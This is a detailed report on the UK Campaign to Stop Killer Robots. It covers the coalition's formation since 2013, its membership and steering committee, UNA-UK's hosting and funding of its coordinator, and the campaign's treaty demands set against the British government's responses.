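# The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the role of UNA-UK

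## How the coalition formed and who belongs to it

The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, also called UK Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), academics and technology workers that wants the British government to support an international treaty on autonomous weapons. The United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), a charity that promotes British support for the UN, hosts the coalition's coordinator. NGOs formed a larger global coalition, Stop Killer Robots, in October 2012 and launched it in London in April 2013. The two coalitions share a cause and several members, but each has its own steering committee, a small group of member organisations that leads it.

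An autonomous weapons system, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. With an ordinary armed drone, by contrast, a remote pilot chooses the target and decides when to fire. Amnesty International UK explained to students in its *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* that designers could build this autonomous function into a tank, a fighter jet or a ship. Older texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), while campaigners say "killer robots", a name that can mislead. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, distinguished the weapons from the self-willed machines of the *Terminator* films.

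It is unclear exactly which weapons count as killer robots, and UNA-UK concedes in *Killer robots* that states have not even agreed on a definition of "autonomous". The Royal Navy's Phalanx system, for example, can defend a ship against missiles in an automatic mode. A Ministry of Defence spokesperson told reporters in April 2013 that a human operator oversees the entire engagement, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reprinted this reply in *Campaign launch in London*. Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce the harm weapons cause, wanted the government to define what it meant by human control. It argued in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) that a person who merely orders a system into the field and leaves it to pick and attack individual targets does not have "meaningful human control". Campaigners want the law to require such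 control, meaning that people must understand and limit what a weapon will do, where, when and to whom.

### The global campaign and its London launch

Academics took up the issue before most NGOs did. In 2009 Sharkey and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists. In March 2012 Article 36 became, by its own account, the first NGO to call for a ban. On 19 October that year, representatives of seven NGOs met in New York and agreed to start a joint campaign. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed them in *Our first year of campaigning* as ICRAC, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' body that opposes weapons of mass destruction. The Women's International League for Peace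 and Freedom (WILPF) and a Japanese NGO, the Association for Aid and Relief, soon joined them on the steering committee. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was the first coordinator.

Article 36 organised the launch, which began on 22 April 2013 with a private conference at Amnesty International UK's Human Rights Action Centre in London. Wareham (2013), in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, counted 65 people from 30 groups, most of them British. The launch statement, issued a day after the event, gave the figures as 60 people from 33 NGOs. Thirteen of the groups had already joined the campaign, and the organisers hoped to recruit the others. Sharkey told the participants that his years of papers and interviews had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel".

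The public part followed on 23 April. After a news conference at the Frontline Club, campaigners crossed to Parliament Square with a talking robot named David Wreckham, which handed out bumper stickers to tourists. *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* (Fortune, 2013) described it standing beside a professor of robotics and Jody Williams, who had won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines. British NGOs then delivered a letter to the Prime Minister, and campaigners briefed members of both Houses in Parliament. According to *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (Article 36, 2013), the retired admiral Lord West told the meeting he found the idea of artificial intelligence choosing targets "quite abhorrent".

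In 2013 the campaigners called for a treaty and national laws to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any reached the battlefield. (The UK campaign now asks for a treaty that prohibits some systems and regulates the rest.) They gave four main reasons for the ban. Machines lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, both of which international humanitarian law requires. Nobody could say whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer would answer for an unlawful killing. If one country deployed the weapons, others would be pushed to follow. And governments that risked fewer of their own soldiers might go to war more readily.

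Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told the conference that campaigning against weapons that did not yet exist was both a handicap and a great advantage, because campaigners had little to point to but armies did not yet depend on the weapons. He cited as a precedent the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which states agreed before the lasers' harm had been proved on the battlefield. Participants also discussed their opponents' arguments. Opponents could argue that autonomous weapons might protect civilians better than human soldiers do, which could create a moral duty to use them. They could also argue that existing law might be enough, or that inspectors might never be able to verify a ban on software. Participants in the workshop on these objections admitted that they did not always have a decisive answer. They replied to the claim about protecting civilians that letting a machine decide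 to kill might cross a moral boundary however well the machine performed.

### From British members to a British coalition

The UK campaign has no documented founding date. In *Drone Wars and 'Killer Robots'*, Drone Wars UK calls itself a founder member of both the global and the UK coalitions but doesn't say when the UK one began. The joint actions of British groups are a better guide to when it formed. At the 2013 conference, participants in the workshop on national campaigning reported that activists coordinating within a country had more often built a "network" than a campaign, which was a fair description of Britain for several years.

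The earliest joint action on record is a letter to David Cameron dated 23 April 2013, on the letterhead of Article 36 (2013). Eleven organisations asked the government to clarify its position, release information on any development of such weapons in the UK, and work for a ban. They wrote as supporters of the global campaign's aims, though not all were members. The phrase "UK members" appears in a statement from November of that year, after states had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva forum that decides by consensus. Amnesty International UK's *States take first step towards curbing the threat of killer robots* lists nine of them after the word "including", so there may have been more.

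By April 2015 the British members had a contact point at UNA-UK. Five of them wrote to the Foreign Secretary, Philip Hammond, under the heading "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, c/o Ben Donaldson, UNA-UK", in a letter that Article 36 published as *UK should be at the forefront of international discussions* (2015). They were still using the global campaign's name. In April 2018 UNA-UK, Article 36 and the Acronym Institute for Disarmament Diplomacy, some of the same groups, signed a letter to Boris Johnson, then Foreign Secretary, without using a campaign name. Academics and small technology firms such as the Shadow Robot Company also signed, according to Article 36's *Tech companies and civil society urge UK to take action* (2018).

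Evidence of a separate body with its own structure dates from 2020, when Amnesty International UK told its student groups that 15 organisations had come together as the UK campaign, and counted them separately from the 165 or more in the global one. That September the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) sent the government a submission in its own name and listed a UK steering committee. In November it wrote to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, with a coordinator, Maiara Folly, among the signatories. In a February 2024 job advert, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2024) credited coordinators and members with groundwork "over the past four years", which is consistent with a 2020 start. It seems reasonable to date the cooperation from April 2013 and the organised coalition from about 2020.

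### Who has belonged to it

No single membership list covers the whole period. The dated documents below are of different types, and an organisation missing from one of them may not have left the coalition. The November 2020 row comes from the letter to Wallace by the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020).

| Date | Kind of list | Organisations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2013 | Signatories who supported the global campaign's aims | Action on Armed Violence, Amnesty International UK, Article 36, Drone Wars UK, Handicap International UK, Human Rights Watch UK, ICRAC, the Methodist Church, Quaker Peace and Social Witness, Reprieve, UNA-UK | Article 36 |
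| November 2013 | "UK members" of the global campaign | Action on Armed Violence, Amnesty International, Article 36, Campaign Against Arms Trade, Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, UNA-UK, War on Want, and the Centre for Peace, Security and Armed Violence Prevention | Amnesty International UK |
| 8 April 2015 | UK-based members who signed a letter | Acronym Institute, Action on Armed Violence, Article 36, ICRAC, UNA-UK | Article 36 |
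| 20 November 2020 | Signatories on behalf of the UK campaign | Acronym Institute, Amnesty International UK, Article 36, Campaign Against Arms Trade, Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Drone Wars UK, Saferworld, Scientists for Global Responsibility, UNA-UK, WILPF-UK | UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |

Only Article 36 and UNA-UK appear in every row. The churches and the legal charity Reprieve signed in April 2013 but are missing from the later lists. By 2020, most of the groups listed worked on disarmament or the arms trade. Amnesty student representatives from Birmingham, Bristol, Edinburgh, Newcastle, Oxford and Warwick universities also signed the 2020 letter.

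Ten organisations signed in November 2020, fewer than the 15 members Amnesty had reported earlier that year. The other five may still have been members but not signed. The coalition does not require its members to agree on everything, and it warned in its September submission that individual members might not endorse every point.

The public record is thinner for later years. In late 2025, the global Stop Killer Robots campaign's list of members by country included, for Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Scientists for Global Responsibility, the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy – UK, the International Observatory of Human Rights and the Centre for Peace, Security and Armed Violence Prevention. These British members of the global coalition may not all belong to the UK campaign, and the UK campaign may have other members. In its 2024 advert, the UK campaign described itself as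 a group of NGOs, academics and campaigners, but acknowledged that academics, technology workers and people who suffer discrimination through AI were under-represented. The coalition evidently consists mainly of NGOs.

UNA-UK's claim to have been a member of the global campaign "since its inception" needs a small correction. It was not among the seven founders of October 2012. Ben Donaldson attended the London conference for UNA-UK, but Wareham did not mark the charity as a member in her list of participants. UNA-UK signed the letter to Cameron the next day, and Amnesty named it as a member in November, so it joined between late April and November 2013. This agrees with UNA-UK's *Launched*, which says the charity has campaigned alongside the global coalition since 2013. Drone Wars UK's claim to be a founder member of the global campaign is similarly imprecise, since Wareham did not mark it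 as a member either.

### The UK steering committee

The September 2020 submission lists Amnesty International UK, Article 36, Drone Wars UK, UNA-UK and WILPF-UK as the members of the UK steering committee. Representatives of the same five organisations signed *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021) for the committee in December 2021.

Amnesty International UK brings a mass membership and a human rights argument that covers policing and border control as well as war. Its student groups ask universities to pledge publicly not to contribute to the development of killer robots. Oliver Feeley-Sprague, who runs its work on arms and policing, signed the letter to Cameron in 2013 and was still signing for Amnesty in 2021.

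Article 36, a small group of policy specialists, is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that calls for scrutiny of new weapons. It contributes close analysis of legal terms and of statements by ministers and officials. Other members draw on this work. In *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, Burt told a House of Lords committee that Drone Wars UK uses Article 36's approach to defining autonomy in weapons.

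Drone Wars UK does investigative research. *Off the Leash* (2018) examined the development of autonomous military systems in Britain, and the group's later studies covered military AI, air defence systems and Ministry of Defence policy. The group regards armed drones as a gateway to autonomous weapons. The global campaign treated that link cautiously in 2013, when it declined to widen its demand to include a ban on armed drones.

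UNA-UK dates from 1945 and is independent of the UN, receiving no money from it. It offers the coalition a base in London, contacts among policymakers and a long record on arms control. In a report on killer robots for the charity, Donaldson, Carver and Allde (2018) traced that record through nuclear disarmament, landmines and cluster munitions.

WILPF-UK is the British section of an international women's peace organisation founded in 1915. It links the campaign to feminist and anti-militarist groups and has published technical material, including the UK campaign's 2021 papers on problems across the life cycle of an autonomous weapon. It published its *Letter to the Prime Minister* (2023) together with the campaign's briefing on why a UN General Assembly resolution mattered.

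By early 2024, the advert for a new coordinator named only three committee members, UNA-UK, WILPF-UK and Drone Wars UK, which would interview candidates. Amnesty and Article 36 may still have been on the committee. The coalition called the three "UK members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots steering committee", which readers could easily take to mean the global committee.

The global committee is a separate body with twelve members, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, and neither UNA-UK nor Drone Wars UK is one of them. WILPF's international organisation was a member in 2013 and was still listed as one by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), but it no longer is. Article 36 belongs to both the global and UK committees. Amnesty does too, in a sense, though its international secretariat leads the global work while its British section sits on the UK committee. People also move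 between the two coalitions. Elizabeth Minor, who signed the 2021 letter for Article 36, became head of policy at the global campaign in August 2025.

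## How UNA-UK hosts and coordinates the campaign

UNA-UK is a small charity that had about ten staff on average in the year to June 2024, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). It campaigns on killer robots, nuclear disarmament and the way the UN chooses its senior officials. In UNA-UK's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), the trustees say the killer robots work aims to get the government to support a treaty on autonomous weapons, take part in negotiating it and then join it.

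UNA-UK hires the campaign's coordinator, receives the grants that pay for the post and offers a desk at its offices in Whitehall Court, beside the Ministry of Defence. In November 2020 the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote to the Defence Secretary from those offices and asked him to reply to a UNA-UK email account. UNA-UK later gave the same account as the contact for MPs and peers who wanted to join the campaign's parliamentary network. The charity also reprints the campaign's articles on its website and runs the secretariat of the all-party parliamentary group on the UN, an informal body of MPs and peers whose events have helped the campaign make contacts.

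Descriptions differ on whether UNA-UK hosts the whole campaign or only its coordinator. In a report on universities, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2022) described UNA-UK as host of the whole campaign and printed the charity's registration number. Elsewhere on UNA-UK's site, the campaign described itself in almost the same paragraph but said that UNA-UK hosted only the coordinator. The narrower description is more common. In its *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons*, UNA-UK called the campaign "a coalition to which we provide the coordinator", and it used similar words in 2023 and 2025.

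The UK campaign coalition appears to have no legal identity of its own, so UNA-UK signs its contracts and answers to its funders. The other members remain independent organisations with their own staff and policies.

It can be hard to tell whether UNA-UK is writing for itself or for the coalition. In its summary of 2022, it described the parliamentary work as something it did with "partners" in the campaign, then announced that the campaign would send evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into the governance of AI. In its 2025 annual report, UNA-UK described a February 2025 roundtable as "our first parliamentary event in collaboration with" a human rights group of MPs and UNA-UK itself, evidently because the charity had pasted in text that the campaign wrote.

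### Who decides policy

UNA-UK hosts the campaign but is one of several members of its steering committee, and the surviving letters reflect this. In November 2020, Ben Donaldson signed as UNA-UK's head of campaigns, while Maiara Folly signed separately as the campaign's coordinator. Cole, Donaldson and colleagues signed the committee's December 2021 letter to the government in alphabetical order, and the letter does not indicate that UNA-UK ranked above the other members.

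Other members also do much of the policy work. UNA-UK reported that Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 represented the UK coalition when states met in New York in May 2025 to discuss autonomous weapons. The coalition drafted a letter to the Secretary of State to support Minor's visit. UNA-UK also reported that the coalition "collectively developed a values policy and a statement policy" in 2024. It does not describe either policy, but the statement policy presumably covers how the coalition issues statements in its members' names.

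This evidence suggests that the members decide policy together, but it doesn't show how they settle disagreements. The coalition does not appear to have published a constitution, voting rules or minutes, so an outsider cannot tell whether the steering committee votes, whether one member can block a statement, or how far the coordinator may act without asking. UNA-UK has some power that the other members lack, because it holds the coordinator's contract and must spend restricted grants on the purposes the funder set. No source shows UNA-UK using this position to overrule the other members.

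### The 2024 advertisement

The fullest account of the coordinator's job is an advertisement that the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots posted on 26 February 2024. The coalition wanted a part-time consultant to start in April and work towards the coming general election. UNA-UK would hire the consultant but had only one of the three places on the interview panel.

The total fee was £16,800, with money from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a grant-making foundation. The coalition expected at least 48 days' work "spread throughout 2024", which comes to £350 a day at that minimum. It also said that the work would average "roughly 2 days per week", which does not match the 48-day figure. Two days a week for the roughly 39 weeks from the start of April to the end of December would make about 78 days, reducing the fee to about £215 a day.

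The coalition may have meant 48 days as a minimum and expected more, but applicants could not have known which figure to plan around. The difference matters because a self-employed consultant normally gets no paid holiday, sick pay or employer's pension contributions.

The consultant had to attend monthly online meetings of the coalition and its working groups. Otherwise the hours were flexible, and the coalition would judge the work by results. The coalition preferred someone who lived in London or could travel there, and it had a small budget for expenses. It could extend the contract if the work went well and funding was available.

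The list of duties was long for a post of one or two days a week:

- **Coordination:** arrange the coalition's meetings, keep records of them and follow the progress of each strand of work.
- **Coalition building:** recruit new organisations, especially from the groups that were under-represented.
- **Advocacy:** build relationships with the main political parties, add to the network of sympathetic parliamentarians and coordinate lobbying.
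- **Education and communication:** keep members informed about events at the UN, and run press work, public events and social media.
- **Grants:** report to funders on activities and impact, and contribute to new applications.

The job was meant to drive political advocacy before an election, yet the coalition called experience of writing and reporting on grant applications "essential" and experience of lobbying the government or working with parliamentarians only "desirable". Committee members already had years of practice dealing with ministers and officials, so the coalition perhaps needed a skilled lobbyist less than someone who could help maintain its grant funding.

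The coalition had two main "workstreams", one political and one on technology. The coordinator supported the workstream leaders and kept track of progress. The political workstream covered parties, parliamentarians and lobbying. The advertisement has less detail on the technology workstream, though the coalition wanted "tech-leaders" to have a say in its work and more tech workers among its members. This division lets members contribute to the part of the campaign they know best. UNA-UK uses the same word differently in its annual reports, where the entire killer robots campaign is one "workstream" of the charity.

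### Coordinators and other staff

The coordinator post and the organised coalition both date from about 2020. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust's *Annual Report 2020* lists a grant to UNA-UK that year for the UK campaign, and Folly was coordinator by November. Before then, Donaldson, a member of UNA-UK's staff, had acted as a contact point for the British members.

Folly is the only coordinator before 2024 whose name appears in these records. The 2024 advertisement mentions "previous coordinators", which suggests there was at least one more, although the coalition may have been counting Taniel Yusef, who had a different title. Yusef gave evidence to a parliamentary group on AI in September 2022 as "Tech Developers Coordinator" of the UK campaign, according to Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022). For the same meeting, UNA-UK listed Yusef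 as a campaign member from WILPF. Yusef had also signed for WILPF-UK in 2020 and 2021, so this may have been a role filled by a member organisation rather than a second post at UNA-UK.

Andrew (Andy) Bailey became coordinator in April 2024. UNA-UK said he had experience working with coalitions and Parliament. He spoke for the UK campaign at a roundtable in Westminster in July 2025, where UNA-UK introduced him as from "the UK arm" of Stop Killer Robots and gave no job title. He was probably still coordinator then, but his title is certain only at the time of his appointment.

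The coordinator brings together other people's contributions to the campaign and has never been its only worker. Rianna Nayee sub-edited the 2022 report on universities and handled the applications for the 2024 post at UNA-UK. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also recruited Junior Fellows to campaign on university campuses. In 2025 Tim Street of British Pugwash, the British branch of the scientists' organisation that helped to found the global campaign, led the research for an update of the universities report.

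### The grants behind the post

The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust has been the main funder throughout. The grants that appear in its 2020 report and in UNA-UK's accounts are these:

| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose or term | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust | £45,469 | The UK campaign, for 12 months | Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust |
| Year to June 2023 | Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust | £50,000 | Arms control work | UNA-UK |
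| Year to June 2024 | Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust | £50,000 | Arms control work | UNA-UK |
| Year to June 2024 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | £3,032 | UNA-UK's work on killer robots | UNA-UK |
| November 2024 | Stop Killer Robots | $5,000 | Research and events on universities | UNA-UK |
| December 2024 | Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust | £82,500 | Extension for 18 months from January 2025 | UNA-UK |

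The list is incomplete because it has nothing for the year to June 2022, when the coalition was active and may well have had a grant. The trust's four payments total just under £228,000, but UNA-UK labelled the two £50,000 payments only as "arms control" money and may have spent part of them on other projects. The coordinator's fee of £16,800 was about a third of one of those annual payments. UNA-UK's accounts report the trust's money as a single fund, so they don't show how much of the remainder went on research, events or the charity's own overheads.

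Even so, the campaign is cheap to run. The latest extension is worth £55,000 a year and gives members a shared coordinator, whom few of them could easily pay for alone. UNA-UK reported that in the year to June 2025 the coalition held regular strategy days, gained five new member organisations and became much more active. This is the host's own account, and UNA-UK did not name the new members or give figures for the increase in activity. Still, recruiting members and bringing them together were among the coordinator's advertised duties, and a coalition without paid staff would struggle to find time for either.

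The arrangement's weakness is its short-term funding, which comes largely from one source. The trust's 2020 grant lasted a year, while half of the 22 grants in its peace and security programme that year lasted three years. By the end of June 2024, when Bailey had been in the post for less than three months, UNA-UK had spent all the restricted money it had received from the trust. Until the extension began in January 2025, his work must have depended on further payments from the trust or on other funds.

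UNA-UK, the campaign's host, lost its chair and head of campaigns in the year to June 2024, and its chief executive stepped down that July. A permanent successor, Jane Kinninmont, did not start until June 2025. Income fell from about £1.03 million to £480,000 in the year to June 2025, leaving a deficit of £330,571, and the trustees expected another deficit the following year. The charity still had £576,445 in unrestricted general funds, enough to pay its staff for about 14 months, and the auditors had no serious doubt that it could keep operating for at least another year.

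A solvent charity can still drop a project when its grant ends, as UNA-UK had just done with Blue Smoke, which monitored senior appointments at the UN. Blue Smoke relied on a grant from the Open Society Foundations that ended in September 2024, and UNA-UK could find no other money. But the members of the killer robots campaign could carry on without a coordinator, as the British groups did before 2020, though probably with fewer joint actions.

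The global campaign once had a similar arrangement. Mines Action Canada, one of its founding members, managed its money and staff until Stop Killer Robots became an active Swiss association in 2025 and set up an independent secretariat in Geneva. For a British coalition with one part-time consultant, a separate legal body would probably cost more than it was worth. It would also still need a funder, which is the main problem.

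The trust's extension ran to June 2026. UNA-UK planned to seek renewals for its existing campaigns under a new strategy that began in January 2026. It is unclear whether UNA-UK secured a renewal for the coordinator's post or still hosts the post in late 2026.

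## What the campaign asks for and how the government answers

The UK campaign has always wanted a treaty, but its position on how much the treaty should forbid has changed. The government has also changed its wording, but it has not endorsed a treaty.

### From a ban to a treaty in two parts

The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *submission to the 2020 Integrated Review* (2020), a response to the government's review of defence and foreign policy, asked ministers to work for a legal prohibition on developing, deploying or using lethal autonomous weapons. It called for states to act pre-emptively, as the global campaign had in 2013. But it also included the global campaign's more detailed recommendations for a treaty that would ban only some autonomous weapons. The treaty would cover a broad range of weapons that rely on sensors, prohibiting those that target people or that nobody can meaningfully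 control and regulating the rest.

By December 2021 the main demand had become a two-part treaty. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told Ben Wallace that the treaty should prohibit weapons capable of targeting humans autonomously and guarantee meaningful human control over the use of force. The campaign counted 69 states in favour. It also wanted a promise that the products of publicly funded research would never go into a lethal autonomous weapon. The tone was friendly, and the steering committee acknowledged "significant overlaps" between its objectives and the government's.

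The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots put its demand more mildly after a parliamentary roundtable on 4 February 2025. It wrote that the treaty "would not provide an outright ban" and would let states develop the weapons within agreed rules. It described "controls" on weapons that target people autonomously, whereas the 2021 letter had demanded a prohibition. That July, Andy Bailey of the campaign called for strict regulation of systems that pick out individuals by facial recognition. Both remarks come from write-ups of panel discussions, so the coalition may not have meant to change its policy. It may only have wanted to reassure MPs that Britain could keep most of its weapons.

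The older demand for a "pre-emptive ban" still appears in UNA-UK's *Campaign to stop killer robots*. UNA-UK describes the UK coalition's aim there as a treaty against weapons that target humans and escape meaningful control, then says that the global campaign wants the ban. On its own, the page could leave a minister unsure which of the two UNA-UK is asking for.

### How the government's wording changed

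The government used to say, in the wording UNA-UK quotes, that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". What this pledge covered depended on the definition of "fully autonomous". UNA-UK thought the British threshold was too permissive, and in 2020 the coalition suspected that the pledge applied only to the most sophisticated weapons that might one day exist.

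In November 2021 the government committed instead to keeping "context-appropriate human involvement" when the armed forces used lethal force. The coalition called this "highly caveated" and asked whether a person would always be "in the loop" for a decision to use such force. The new commitment could apply to many more weapons than the old pledge, which was narrow but fairly easy to understand. However, it left the government to judge how much involvement each context required.

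The Ministry of Defence set out the position more fully in its 2022 policy statement on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. As UNA-UK quotes it, the government opposed creating or using weapons that lacked "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", adopting the campaigners' word "meaningful". But the government also warned that human supervision might be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint" on a weapon's performance, and later told peers that people can control a system by setting its operating limits in advance.

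Campaigners hoped for a change after Labour took office in 2024. That September Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules", which the coalition took as an early sign of progress. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that when ministers were asked in October whether they supported a treaty, they answered that Britain was working constructively in the existing Geneva talks.

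The government's 2025 defence review then made autonomous systems part of its plans for the armed forces. On 30 June the Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours asked whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate. According to Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, replied that compliance with international humanitarian law was "absolutely essential". When Campbell-Savours pressed for specific measures to prevent harm, Pollard pointed to Britain's legal obligations, values and part in international dialogue. He did not mention human control or repeat either of the earlier pledges.

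### Whether existing law is enough

The government's main argument against a treaty is that international humanitarian law already governs these weapons. In August and September 2022, peers put nine written questions to the government, including one from the Bishop of Oxford asking whether it would support a legal instrument that combined prohibitions with regulation. The government replied that it would not, because existing law already provided a "framework for regulation". In its response, which UNA-UK published, the coalition accepted that this law was a starting point but argued that almost a decade of international debate had shown it to be insufficient. UNA-UK points out elsewhere that states also interpret the law differently.

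Experts speaking at the campaign's own events have conceded part of the government's case. Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the February 2025 roundtable that the gap lay in how the law was interpreted, not in the law itself, and that this had allowed permissive uses of autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School argued at the July event that weapons without meaningful human control cannot meet existing legal standards. If Docherty is right, the law already forbids those weapons, and a treaty provision on them would mainly spell out what the law requires.

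The government is willing to set out how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a collection kept by WILPF's disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will, includes draft articles that Britain sponsored with the United States and nine other countries. They propose "prohibitions and other regulatory measures" based on that law. Reaching Critical Will also lists a 2022 British proposal for a document on how the law applies to these weapons.

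The two sides are closer than they seem from the slogans. They disagree about whether the rules should be binding and whether states should add new ones. The coalition wants a treaty because it considers a legal instrument states' strongest tool for setting the "clear international norms" that the government says it wants. A ban on targeting people would almost certainly go beyond existing law as the government reads it.

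### Whether a treaty can cover weapons that states have not defined

In 2022 the government also objected that states had not agreed on definitions, so a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems". The coalition called this a mischaracterisation, since working out common definitions would be part of the negotiations. It added that the government would need its own definitions anyway, because it had declared some weapons unacceptable.

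Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told the July 2025 roundtable that a decision may be split between a weapon's onboard software and data processing in the cloud, which makes it hard to say where autonomy begins. Docherty's answer was to base a treaty on principles such as human control and accountability, because a list of prohibited technologies would soon go out of date.

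States have since done much of the work that the government said was missing. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed provisional wording in late 2025. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a final report that includes a characterisation of these weapons. British diplomats "warmly" welcomed the report, so the government would find it hard to repeat its 2022 objection. However, states accepted the report without deciding whether a treaty would follow, and a general description of autonomous weapons does not settle which of them to prohibit.

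### Whether a treaty would harm research

The government feared that a ban on undefined weapons would also cover "legitimate research" on AI and autonomy. The coalition responded by citing what the government had told a House of Lords committee examining the law of the sea. The government had said that Britain should have new legislation on remotely piloted and autonomous vessels "when parliamentary time allows", with the stated aim of stopping regulatory hurdles from slowing innovation. The coalition asked, in effect, why new law should help innovation at sea but hinder it in weapons.

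The comparison with shipping shows that the government does not believe new law always holds back technology, but it is weaker than the coalition suggested. Shipping law largely assumes a crew on board, so operators may need new rules before they can use autonomous vessels at all, whereas a weapons treaty would prohibit developers from building certain weapons. A government could support new shipping rules and worry about a weapons treaty without contradicting itself.

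The campaign also argues that many technologists want a treaty. It cites a 2017 letter in which more than 100 robotics experts, led by Elon Musk and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, called for international action. In its 2020 submission, the coalition argued that engineers who fear misuse of their work may take jobs elsewhere, so British support for a ban could attract talent. This is plausible, but the experts' opinions don't establish how a treaty would affect laboratories. The government also gave no evidence of lost research to support its fear. The coalition does want to restrict some work. In its 2021 letter, it asked for a treaty against *developing* weapons that target people, and for transparency about military funding in universities. Whether that harms "legitimate" research depends on whether one considers such weapons a legitimate aim.

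### Whether machines may target people

The disagreement here is as much about morality as law. The coalition considers it "digital dehumanisation" to turn people into objects for a machine to sense and kill, however accurate the machine is. It has long doubted that machines can tell civilians from fighters, and it also warns of biased algorithms. Bailey cited the reported use of two systems, Gospel and Lavender, that draw on personal data to give individuals "strike scores".

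In 2022, the Bishop of Oxford asked the government for an assurance that a human would supervise any decision to take a life, and for its assessment of the ethical problems of targeting people. By the coalition's account, the government gave no such assurance and did not say that it had made an assessment. It acknowledged only general ethical concerns about misuse and breaches of the law. The coalition considered it inadequate to say that humanitarian law does not yet prohibit such weapons.

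The coalition accepts much of what the government says about control. It agrees that a person need not watch every shot, and that people can also keep control by limiting where a weapon operates, for how long and against what kinds of target, as they do with missile defences. It wanted the government to say where it would set those limits, and suggested asking whether users must understand the actual effects a weapon will have in a given place. Participants in the July 2025 roundtable said that an operator with only seconds to approve a target does not have meaningful control.

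The demand for a specific prohibition has important supporters outside the campaign. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) recommended that a treaty prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and limit others to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted a similar prohibition. But the expert group had not included one in its draft, and Article 36 conceded in September 2025 that this was unlikely to change soon. Even if states had agreed to negotiate on that draft, the campaign would still have had to win its central demand.

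### Whether Geneva is the right place

The government prefers to discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW, which decides by consensus. In November 2025 an MP asked whether it supported treaty negotiations in 2027. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the CCW was "the appropriate forum" (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2025). He argued that its conclusions would have "the most meaningful impact" because it was inclusive, expert and consensus-based. He did not say whether the government supported a treaty. A serious argument for the government's position is that a treaty without Russia or the United States might bind few of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

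The coalition replies that Russia can use the same rule to block any progress. At the February 2025 roundtable, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt said that some Western states hesitated to proceed without China and Russia, but that waiting for everyone could be harmful. Panellists suggested that willing states might negotiate outside the UN. The coalition had already pointed out in 2020 that Britain belongs to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which other states negotiated outside the CCW. The government has also seen CCW talks stall. In a working paper of November 2025, the United Kingdom (2025) expressed "disappointment" that procedural and administrative business had taken up that year's whole meeting.

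Article 36 argues more sharply that Britain praises the CCW but will not push it forward. In May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement in New York that called the CCW the world's "best opportunity" for progress. Article 36 believes the aim was to discourage discussion elsewhere. Yet when 42 states declared in Geneva that September that they were ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft, Britain did not join them, although France, Germany and 12 other NATO members did. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on the draft to the CCW's November meeting on behalf of 44 states, which again did not include Britain.

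In its own paper for that meeting, Britain supported the draft as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations" but did not mention negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on the text, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the global campaign's monitoring project.

### The review conference of November 2026

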